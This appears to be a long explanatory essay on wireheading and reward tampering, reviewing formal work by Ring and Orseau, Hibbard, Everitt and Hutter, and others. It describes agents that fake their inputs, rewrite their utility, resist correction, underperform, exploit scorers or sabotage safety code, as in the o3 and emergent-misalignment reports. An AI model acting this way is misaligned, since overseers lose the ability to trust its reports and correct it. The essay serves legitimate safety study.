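Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their conclusions about the first three agents depend on several assumptions:

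- The agent has a box and has explored enough to be confident of it. Exploration isn't guaranteed, since they also show that a related agent can come to believe an action is dangerous and never try it again.
- The agent's utility can be satisfied by its inputs alone.
- Using the box costs the agent nothing. The environment can't see what program the box is running, and the agent can't die.
- The agent plans well enough to find the best strategy.

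The results do not depend on AIXI's particular weights for programs. As Hibbard notes, the same arguments work for any prior.

Ring and Orseau then drop the assumption that the agent cannot die, by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. With its code intact, it can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. Because it gets the maximum reward exactly when it survives, the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for staying alive.

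An agent that has taken over its own reward may remain active. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace what they see, so they can no longer detect danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before using the delusion box. But if the real goal is dangerous to pursue, the agent may prefer the box from the start.

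### Scoring the plan instead of predicting the score

Designers could try to protect the reward signal by building its source into the agent, perhaps as a sealed unit that punishes any attempt to open it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that this only postpones the problem, because an agent that understands how the unit works and wants a high output from it will still be motivated to take control of it.

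Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a different kind of agent, the *observation-utility maximizer*. The difference shows in how the two agents evaluate a plan:

reward maximizer: Σ P(*r* | plan) × *r*

observation-utility maximizer: Σ P(*h* | plan) × *U*(*h*).

A reward maximizer predicts how much reward it will receive and prefers plans that make that number large. An observation-utility maximizer predicts a history and applies a fixed function *U* to it. Suppose a traveller on a hotel bed considers shaking her step counter. If she is a reward maximizer, she judges the plan by the ten thousand steps she predicts the counter will show. If she is an observation-utility maximizer, she predicts an evening on the bed with the counter in her hand and judges the plan by how much walking that involves. Changing the counter wouldn't help her, because she doesn't use its reading to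 judge the plan. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that an advanced reward maximizer works against one safeguard after another, and that switching to observation-utility maximization removes the problem.

Using a fixed *U* removes the problem of tampering with the source of the score. The agent can still tamper with its observations, and it computes *U* from them. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also applies a fixed function to its observations, and it uses the delusion box. If *U* gives the maximum score to any history that contains the view from the summit, a false view earns the same score as a real one.

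*U* could also depend on the agent's own actions. It could then give no credit for a view that appeared just after the agent programmed the box to display it. But a function of the whole record need not work this way. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* makes this objection to a version of AIXI whose utility covers the entire sequence of actions and observations, since the function still receives only what the agent can see. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also generalize AIXI to utilities over interaction histories. This allows more kinds of utility function, but whether a faked observation counts still depends on the function chosen.

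### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard proposes that the agent should use the record to estimate the state of the world, and assign value to that estimated state. He starts with the example of his own dogs. They are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. He is judging their happiness by his model of the world, not by anything he currently observes. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make this model wrong.

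A *model-based utility function* works in two steps. The agent first finds the program *q* that best explains its history, allowing for how probable each program was to begin with. This program has internal states that stand for the state of the world. The agent then computes

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*),

where each *z* is a possible sequence of those internal states. The result is still a function of the agent's history, as in Ring and Orseau's model, but the agent now treats the history as evidence.

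One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to guessing the position of a switch. Every fourth step, the switch moves to "on" or "off" at random, and it stays there in between. The agent sees the switch on a display, which it can also override. At each step it guesses the next position and gets a utility of 1 if the guess matches the switch. If it watches the display, it is right three times out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. If it permanently overrides the display, it has only an even chance at every step and its average drops to 0.5, so it leaves the display alone.

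If the utility instead compared the guess with the display, the agent could override the display to match every guess and score 1 each time, which beats 0.875. The two versions differ only in what the utility compares the guess with.

An agent's utility can depend on something it never observes. In Hibbard's other example, it depends on a hidden variable that repeats the value one of the visible variables had a step earlier. The visible variables follow a regular pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of a break at each step. An agent that stops watching them will gradually lose track of the hidden variable, so again it has a reason not to falsify its inputs.

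This reason is only as strong as the agent's need for information. In the switch example, the agent could override the display for three steps out of four with no loss, as long as it looked once after each random move. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* argues that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. That gives the agent a reason to keep some way of observing the world, but not to keep every sensor accurate at every moment.

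### When the model is wrong

A model-based utility function refers to things in a model that does not exist yet when the designer writes the function, so the designer has to supply descriptions for the agent to match later. Hibbard imagines a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in the model it has learned. If nothing fits the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions, but he offers his two examples as demonstrations, not as a general proof.

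The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, agrees but argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems long before it wireheads. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The reply doesn't account for errors that affect the sensors alone. Suppose the agent with the switch wrongly believes that overriding the display moves the switch itself. It will then expect to score 1 by overriding the display, so its model-based utility will lead it to do what that utility was supposed to prevent. In Hibbard's example, the agent can discover the error by overriding the display for a step or two and then letting go. The display returns to its earlier position, so something behind it must have kept that position. An agent that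 never made this test could have an excellent model of everything else and still make this mistake.

If an agent is part of the world, its model can also go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately simple agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses them to track how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to deceive the first. They admit that treating the parts as separate agents with their own goals isn't very realistic. But the example shows that defining utility on a model protects the agent only if no part of the agent has an incentive to corrupt the model.

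### Treating reward as evidence

Rewards have a great advantage over utility functions because a person can give a reward without knowing how to define success. To write a utility function on states of the world, a designer must also understand how the agent represents those states, which may be impossible if the agent is a neural network. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep this advantage by letting the agent use rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function.

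In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s*. A person with the true utility function looks at the state and issues the reward that function assigns to it, but the agent sees only what its sensor shows, and the action may have changed the sensor. The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the sensor will show reward *r* in state *s*. *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function. The agent can use *C*(*u*) to compute *C*(*r* | *s*), the probability that the true utility function assigns reward *r* to state *s*.

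Learning from rewards does not remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that can reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions, which both assign 0 to the neutral position, but the first assigns −1 to a loss and the second assigns +1. The program correctly assigns the first a higher probability, 2/3. Suppose it loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to always read +1. Only the second function fits a loss with a reward of +1, so the program expects to become certain that losing is good, and it values this plan at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the program prefers to lose and deceive itself.

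In general, after the sensor shows a reward *r*, only utility functions that assign the state exactly the value *r* remain possible, so the agent values the outcome at *r* whatever the state is like. Without a further constraint, it behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximizer.

Everitt and Hutter's constraint is that the agent may take an action only if, for every state *s* that could result and every reward *r*,

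*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*).

The probability the agent assigns to its sensor showing a given reward must equal the probability it assigns to that reward being correct for the state. If the chess program loses with its sensor fixed at +1, the sensor is certain to show +1, but the program assigns only a 1/3 probability to +1 being the correct reward for a loss, so the constraint rules out this plan. Losing with an unaltered sensor is allowed and is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

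For every allowed action, Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's value reduces to

Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*),

summed over all states and utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out. The agent can still learn from the reward it sees, but it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a particular direction. Deciding to look in the fridge should not make you more confident that there is milk, although seeing the milk should. They adapt this idea from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, who studied agents that manipulate the process by which they acquire values. Armstrong considers the problem fully solvable for agents with probabilities over utility functions, but warns that this design may be too restrictive.

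The constraint is attractive because nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering. The agent only compares two of its own probabilities. It does let some harmless tampering through. In the neutral position the program may freeze its sensor at 0, for example, because the sensor would have shown 0 anyway. (Everitt and Hutter say that it may also do this after a loss, or swap +1 and −1. By their own definition it may not, since a sensor frozen at 0 shows a reward that neither function gives to a loss, and a swapped one shows +1 with a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3.)

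### A test in twenty states

Everitt and Hutter also tried the method in a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions and 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed in sign, stuck at −3, or stuck at +3, the highest reward. The agent could move directly to any state. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The constrained agent first worked out *C*(*u*) from its reward predictions in two states where the experimenters knew the sensor was accurate, and then chose among the allowed actions. Under most settings, the only allowed actions led to states with an accurate sensor.

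The constrained agent could not take a forbidden action, so its good behaviour was expected. The more informative result is that two trusted states were enough for it to work out which other states to avoid. However, the experimenters chose those two carefully, and an agent with more utility functions would generally need more trusted states. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens when no distribution *C* matches the agent's reward predictions exactly. Their proof also covers only one action and one reward, so it doesn't show how an agent would behave if it kept acting and learning.

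The constraint stops the agent from manipulating the evidence about which utility function is true, but one of the candidate functions may itself be high when the sensor has been manipulated. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function equal to whatever reward the sensor shows. It is highest when the sensor is stuck at the maximum, so an agent that gave this function enough weight would want to tamper with the sensor. They prove that the incentive disappears if utility depends only on the *inner state*, meaning everything in the world except the distortion of the sensor.

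An agent can't rule out the dangerous utility functions from experience while its sensor is accurate, because "winning is good" and "a sensor that shows a win is good" predict the same rewards. Their relative probabilities therefore stay where the designer set them. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest using functions that add up the value of many small parts of the agent's representation of the world. If the sensor occupies only a few of these parts, tampering with it can't change the total much. This assumes that the person giving rewards cares about all parts of the world roughly equally, but a chess judge cares only about the board.

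### Pointing at something in the world

All these remedies need a way to connect the agent's utility to the right thing. For instance, an agent meant to learn what humans want has to identify the humans. Demski and Garrabrant warn that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading. A recognizer that works well on ordinary scenes may also accept a shop dummy in an unusual pose as human, and an agent searching for the easiest way to satisfy "humans" has a reason to find that pose.

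An agent that wants to satisfy human preferences could change those preferences, even if its sensors are accurate, its model of the world is correct, and it has identified the right people. Demski and Garrabrant write that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking more of it. The agent could give people this drug because their new preferences would be easy to satisfy.

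Demski and Garrabrant see some promise in changing where the feedback comes from, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2017. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that same state, so a corrupted sensor can give its own state the highest reward. In *decoupled* reinforcement learning, feedback about a state comes from other states. For example, a traveller could ask a friend at breakfast what he thinks of spending the evening shaking a step counter, instead of reading the counter at the end of the evening. The agent can then learn the right values even if some of the feedback is corrupt. But the friend must understand the plan he is judging, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that people giving feedback to a more capable agent may not know enough to understand its plans.

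## Which moment's values judge the plan

An agent with accurate sensors can still get a perfect score without earning it if it can change its scoring function. Suppose the traveller's hotel offers a pill that changes her values so that she would rate every day afterwards 10 out of 10. The pill is her best option according to the tastes she will have after taking it, but it may be pointless or harmful according to her present tastes.

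*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice for agents that can rewrite themselves. With each action, the agent does something in the world and chooses its next utility function. In a second version, it chooses its next policy directly. The model allows any change at any step, which overstates what a real system could do. But an agent can change itself without access to its source code. For example, a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock has also changed how it will act.

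### Three ways to value a change of values

Write *u*ₜ for the utility function the agent has now, at step *t*, and *u*ₖ₊₁ for the one it will have just after choosing its action at a later step *k*. Let *h*ₖ be the history up to and including step *k*, leaving out any record of the agent's changes to itself, and let γ be the discount factor. The paper compares three agents:

hedonistic: E(plan) of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)

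ignorant: E(plan) of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)

realistic: E(actual) of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)

Σ sums over all steps from *t* onwards. E(plan) is the expectation calculated as if the agent's present plan kept choosing its actions, even if the agent modifies itself. E(actual) accounts for how self-modification would change those choices. The hedonistic agent gets its name because it wants to rate its situation highly at every future step, though it need not feel any pleasure.

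We can apply all three to the traveller. She has three sunny days, and we ignore discounting. A walk is worth 8 to her and a day in bed is worth 1. After the pill, every day is worth 10 to her whatever she does, so she has no reason to get up. Suppose she takes it on the first morning, still goes for that day's walk, and spends the other two days in bed.

| Agent | Without the pill | With the pill | Choice |
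|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | Refuses it |

The hedonistic traveller judges each day by the tastes the pill gives her. The ignorant traveller judges by her present tastes but assumes she will keep walking, so she thinks the pill makes no difference. Only the realistic traveller both judges by her present tastes and foresees the two days in bed.

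The hedonistic result holds very generally. If no step can be worth more than 1, no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and an agent reaches that total by adopting a utility function that always returns 1. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. At worst, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its score, and it could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switches it off, and the paper leaves open which to expect.

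Everitt, Filan and colleagues use "wireheading" only for tampering with the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, not for an agent rewriting its own utility function. But the utility function produces the score, so an agent that rewrites it has also secured a high score without succeeding.

An ignorant agent won't seek out the pill, but it also has no reason to avoid it, and it may damage itself by accident. Designers typically build ignorant agents when they think of an agent as standing outside its world, able to act on everything except itself.

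For the realistic agent, the paper proves that self-modification is safe, as judged by the agent's first utility function. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal by that function, and it considers switching to a policy that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so switching would lower its expected utility, and it won't switch. The policy it uses at the next step is therefore still optimal by the first function, and the same reasoning applies again. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster, and the designer doesn't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

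Hibbard reached a similar conclusion earlier, but his agent changes itself only when doing so brings a strict gain. He thought this reasonable because a change that brings no gain isn't worth the effort. The later proof allows the agent to break ties in any way. This matters because Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which are safe only if they break every tie the right way.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. This requirement doesn't rule out tampering with inputs. Ring and Orseau note that the machine would still use their delusion box, which lets an agent alter what it observes.

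### The Simpleton Gambit

The proof also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has changed itself. That assumption fails if the environment can read the agent's code and respond to it. Ring and Orseau explored this possibility in a companion to their paper on the delusion box. In the companion paper, an agent could change its code so that it could no longer pursue its utility at all, which they treat as a kind of death.

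LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a related thought experiment. An agent can get more reward than it could any other way if it turns itself into something that can only repeat a default action. A utility maximizer accepts the offer. If it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

Suppose an agent earns 0.6 a step and has ten steps left, so it expects 6 in total. A simpleton would get 1 a step, 10 in total, if the offer is genuine and nothing if it isn't. The agent should accept if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the offer is genuine, because the offer's expected value is then more than 6.

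A reward-maximizing agent that judges by its present values will still agree to become a simpleton in exchange for more reward. It foresees exactly what it will become and judges the exchange to be good by its current utility function. If the result looks like a disaster to us, that is because we think the agent should care about something other than reward. An agent whose utility was the number of miles it walked would refuse the offer unless it would walk further as a simpleton.

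### When the agent protects the wrong values

A realistic agent keeps its first utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their own solution, since the agent will resist being corrected. An agent that is supposed to learn its values over time has a reason to stop itself from learning, because later lessons would direct its behaviour away from what it values now. If its designers make it occasionally try unpromising actions, so that it doesn't settle on a false picture of the world, it may remove that habit too.

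Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs that avoid this. They start from current-function evaluation, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber, in which the agent scores every later state with its current reward function. The agent must still assume something about its own later actions, and they distinguish two approaches. One agent takes into account that a changed reward function will change its behaviour. The other chooses as if its current reward function will direct all its later actions.

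Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's designers want only diamonds there, but they have installed a function that rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. The agent can also switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1 by standing on certain other squares. The table gives the best behaviour for each design.

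| Design | What it does about the function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, planning for changes | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches | Diamonds |
| Learning the intended function directly | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |
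| Counterfactual function | Works out what the user would have installed | Diamonds |

The agent in the second row is the realistic agent again, which keeps collecting rocks. The one in the third row resembles the ignorant agent. Its ignorance is useful here because an agent that doesn't expect a correction to alter its behaviour has no reason to prevent one. However, it may undo its own work, for example by spending several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after the correction, pushing them out to make room for diamonds. It also won't protect its function from accidents. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its function or that the user can change it.

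Whether an agent plans for changes to its values or ignores them may depend on its learning algorithm. The paper cites work suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, naturally plan for these changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at each later step, may naturally ignore them.

The last two designs in the table try to plan for corrections without resisting them. The direct learner treats what the user says as evidence about a fixed function that its actions cannot influence, so tampering with that evidence would only leave it less well informed. The counterfactual agent works out which function it would have received if it had followed some safe policy chosen in advance, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then pursues that function in the real world.

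Both designs have weaknesses. An agent eager to learn what people want might interrogate them by force. The direct learner depends on the designer's assumptions about how users' behaviour reflects their wishes, and if those are wrong, it may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore suggest a combination in which the agent plans for what it will learn about its goal but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace that process without the agent resisting.

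All the designs assume that the reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If others can inspect it, an agent may change its values to convince them that it will cooperate. The designs also assume that changes to the function give the agent no information. If they do, an agent that plans for changes might tamper with its function just to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

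A change in how an agent represents its beliefs can have the same effect as a change in its values. Hibbard proposed computing reward from the agent's model of the world. If the model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its old model, or to update its reward function to match the new one.

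### A series of small changes

A person's values usually change gradually. Suppose the traveller stays at the hotel for months and divides each day between walking on the coast and going to the bar. If *x* is the share of the day she spends walking and *w* is the share she thinks ideal, she rates the day at 10 − 10(*x* − *w*)². She starts with *w* = 1, so she walks all day and rates the day at 10. The other guests prefer the bar, and they are better company the closer her tastes are to theirs. Each time *w* drops by 0.1, their company adds 0.15 to the value of her day.

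The first change looks worthwhile to her because she gains 0.15 from the company and, by her present standard, loses only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 from walking for nine tenths of the day. Her changed self makes the same calculation from her new starting point and accepts the next change. After ten changes she spends the whole day in the bar. Her first self would rate that day at 0, plus 1.5 for the company, compared with the 10 she started with. Each self approved the change she made, but the first self would reject the result, because the total gain grows in proportion to the number of changes while the loss by her standard grows with the square of that number.

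Each of these selves judged by her current values but made the mistake of looking only one change ahead. By the first self's values, two changes would bring a loss of 0.4 and a gain of 0.3, so she would refuse the first if she knew that the second would follow. If the selves have full foresight and the stay is long enough, we can reason back from the end. The self who faces the tenth change accepts it because no change follows. The self before her refuses the ninth because it would lead to the tenth, and the self before that accepts the eighth because she knows the ninth will be refused. The choices alternate in this way back to the first change, which the traveller refuses.

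The traveller can also drift all the way to the bar without any improvement in the company, if she treats a loss of 0.1 a day as too small to bother about. The losses total 1 by the standards of the ten selves who let it happen, but 10 by her first self's standard. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model of self-modification to imperfectly rational agents, and the safety result no longer holds for them. An agent that doesn't always pick the best action can get exponentially worse as it modifies itself. By contrast, the harm from a somewhat inaccurate model, a slightly wrong goal or the wrong discount rate does not keep growing in this way.

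It isn't obvious that we should judge a plan by the values the agent held when making it. The traveller may have arrived with a narrow idea of a good holiday, and a rule that protected that idea would also have kept her from acquiring a taste for museums. If a machine's designers got its utility function right, drift is a loss. But for a person, or a machine whose utility function needs correcting, current-function evaluation only shows how to carry out present values faithfully, not whether they are worth carrying out.

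### What reward teaches an agent to want

So far we have assumed that an agent has a definite utility function that someone wrote down. A trained agent instead gets its aims from training, and those aims need not match the reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reward changes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. When a reward arrives, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may come to seek out litter, or tidy streets, without ever thinking about reward. If it cares about litter and later discovers that it could set its own reward counter, that plan won't appeal to it, just as a person can believe that a drug would feel wonderful and still not want to try it.

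Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, develops a similar view for agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it, as he thinks human brains do. Such an agent has desires, which attach to concepts in its model, and a simple rule adjusts those desires whenever a reward is higher or lower than the agent expected. The rule roughly credits whatever the agent was thinking about at the time, without any understanding of the world.

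On this account, an agent can come to want the reward signal only if it has a concept of that signal and the updating rule has at some point credited it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, wanting reward and nothing else in the universe. He expects the weak drive to be the more likely danger. The updating rule will sometimes credit the signal itself, but a strong drive would require that it had never credited anything else, and in practice it also credits food and friends. Nearly all humans seem to want to feel good while also caring at least a little about other things.

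The strength of the drive depends partly on timing. If credit goes to whatever came just before the surprise, the reward signal arrives too late to get much of it. The order of learning also matters. A child learns that sweets predict a certain reward, and years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it equally well. By then the reward no longer surprises her, so the updating rule has nothing to correct and the newer concept gets no credit. Byrnes also suggests that designers could find the concept of reward in the agent's model and fix its desirability at neutral, though he doesn't say how they would find it.

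An agent like this judges plans by its current desires, so it is closer to current-function evaluation than to the hedonistic agent. It also shares the problem of resisting correction. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An agent that understood its own updating rule might feel the same way about some of its desires. Byrnes expects such an agent to sabotage the rule by default, unless it has come to like being updated.

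Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make the opposing case in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They consider an agent that plans to maximize its reward and can form hypotheses about where that reward comes from. Suppose a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen is equally consistent with reward depending on the number the box displays or on what the camera sees. The agent could test which is right by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera.

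Such a test can be worth making even if the agent doubts it will work. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left, expects 0.6 a step from honest work, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1. Without the test, it expects 60. If it tries the card and the camera hypothesis is true, it gets 1 at each of the 100 steps. If the hypothesis is false, it gets nothing for one step and then expects 0.6 for each of the other 99, or 59.4 in total. Its expected total with the test is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 59.4, or about 63.5, so it tries the card.

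The two sides disagree more about which agents would make this calculation than about the calculation itself. Cohen and his co-authors assume an agent that already plans to maximize reward and is unsure only of what reward is. Turner and Byrnes deny that training reliably produces such an agent. Their reply is weaker if the learner experiments widely enough to discover tampering during training, because the high reward that followed would strengthen whatever had led to it. It is also weaker the more closely the agent's desires come to match the reward it actually receives, since an agent that valued every plan at exactly its future reward would wirehead. Byrnes leaves open whether a robot with a remote-control reward button would try to grab the remote.

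### Scorers, rewards and trained models

In 2019 Everitt, Hutter and colleagues judged that existing reinforcement-learning agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their rewards. Their closest current example was a hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' moods to get more "likes". They expected tampering to become more common as agents grew more capable, and experiments with language models have since given some direct evidence.

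In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on increasingly serious ways of gaming a task, starting with flattery. They then tested the models in a new setting where a model could edit the code that computed its own reward. A model trained on the whole series rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000. Training on milder forms of gaming can therefore lead to reward tampering, though it rarely did in this experiment.

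Exploiting a test's scorer is much more common. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scorer in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by interfering with how the test measured its program's speed. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought a likely reason for the gap was that o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended such behaviour, it answered no every time. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol reports a later measured case.

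Cases like these don't establish that a model wants reward for its own sake. The score in an evaluation usually isn't the model's reward, because the model isn't being trained at the time. A student who copies the answer key may want the grade, or may only have learned that copying is a way to pass exams. The Denison experiment is stronger evidence, since the models altered the reward itself, but they had already practised related tricks and may have carried over the habit without wanting the reward.

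*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) presents evidence that rewarding the same behaviour can produce different motives. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code meant for AI safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward for cheating was the same in both versions, so what the model learned from it must have depended on how the cheating was presented. That fits Turner's view better than the idea that models absorb the reward as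 their goal, although the experiment didn't directly test whether either model wanted reward.

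## Whether valuing the whole path prevents wireheading

The argument that valuing whole histories protects an agent from wireheading goes like this:

1. An agent that adds up momentary utilities takes a shortcut to a high score, because every step after the shortcut scores high.
2. An agent that values whole histories looks at the entire history containing the shortcut and sees that it is a poor one.
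3. So an agent that values whole histories declines the shortcut.

Nobody seems to have defended the argument in exactly this form, but several authors have made claims similar to parts of it. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, supports something like the first premise. She argues that a reinforcement-learning agent reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it will bring, but with reward in place of pleasure. Because the agent maximizes reward, it will inevitably seek more and more of it. Roff concludes that many old objections to utilitarianism reappear as problems in AI safety, especially in reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

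But hedonistic utilitarianism combines the view that pleasure is what is good with a rule to maximize the total. Roff's comparison doesn't show which of the two leads to wireheading, and the traveller who adds up the miles she has actually walked is also maximizing a total.

The second premise is appealing partly because of how people think about addiction. Hibbard writes that he does not become a meth addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health, his wife and the other people close to him. Adding up the value of each day supports this choice as well as judging the course of his life as a whole does. If a healthy day with his family is worth 5 to him and a day of addiction is worth 1, every day of addiction lowers the total. He avoids addiction because he values health and company and judges his later days by his present values.

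### Four agents over three days

In this invented example, we can vary how an agent combines its days separately from what it values. Four agents each have three days. A day of work produces a true result of 0.6, and the agent's instruments correctly show 0.6. Each agent also has a delusion box, the device from Ring and Orseau's model that lets an agent alter its own inputs. The box can show any reading from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but an agent that uses it gets nothing done, so the true result that day is 0.

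Two of the agents are additive and value a history at the sum of its daily figures. The other two are holistic and value a history at the full sum if each day's figure is higher than the last, and at half the sum otherwise.

| What the agent values | Three days of work | Three days with the box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings, added up | 1.8 | 3 | Box |
| Readings, with improvement | 0.9 | 2.7 | Box |
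| True results, added up | 1.8 | 0 | Work |
| True results, with improvement | 0.9 | 0 | Work |

The holistic agent in the second row has the box show 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 rather than 1 every day, because a flat sequence is worth only half of 3. Its preference for improvement changes how it uses the box, but it still prefers using the box to working. Both agents that value true results go to work, and the additive one prefers work by the wider margin.

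A more sophisticated rule for ranking sequences of readings would not help, because the box can show whichever sequence the rule ranks highest. If the path utility depends only on readings and using the box carries no penalty, using the box is at least as good as working. Working is equally good only if it is certain to produce a sequence that the rule ranks highest.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking. Most reward hacking exploits a reward that poorly captures what the designers wanted, and the remedy is to specify the reward better. In wireheading, the agent tampers with the channel through which it observes its reward, so the design has to prevent it from gaining control of that channel. Replacing a sum of readings with a holistic function of them changes only the specification and leaves the channel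 just as open to tampering.

An agent also doesn't need to value a whole path to refuse the box. In Everitt and Hutter's model of value learning, the agent acts once and reaches one state, so there is no course of events to value. They still compare the model to Nozick's experience machine, writing that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine and an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

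The argument may get some of its plausibility from treating an additive agent as short-sighted. An additive agent also considers every step of its history before it chooses, and if it values readings, this can make wireheading more likely. Suppose the box takes a day to build, during which the reading is 0. An agent that cared only about today's reading would go to work and get 0.6. One that added up all three days would build the box, because its readings would total 2 (0 + 1 + 1), compared with 1.8 for three days of work.

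A holistic rule can also have side effects. If the agent in the last row of the table can work below its full capacity, it can produce true results of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. It values this history at 1.5, compared with 0.9 for doing its best every day. A designer who had added the rule to prevent wireheading would get less work from the agent without any added protection, since valuing true results was already enough.

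### A utility function over the whole record

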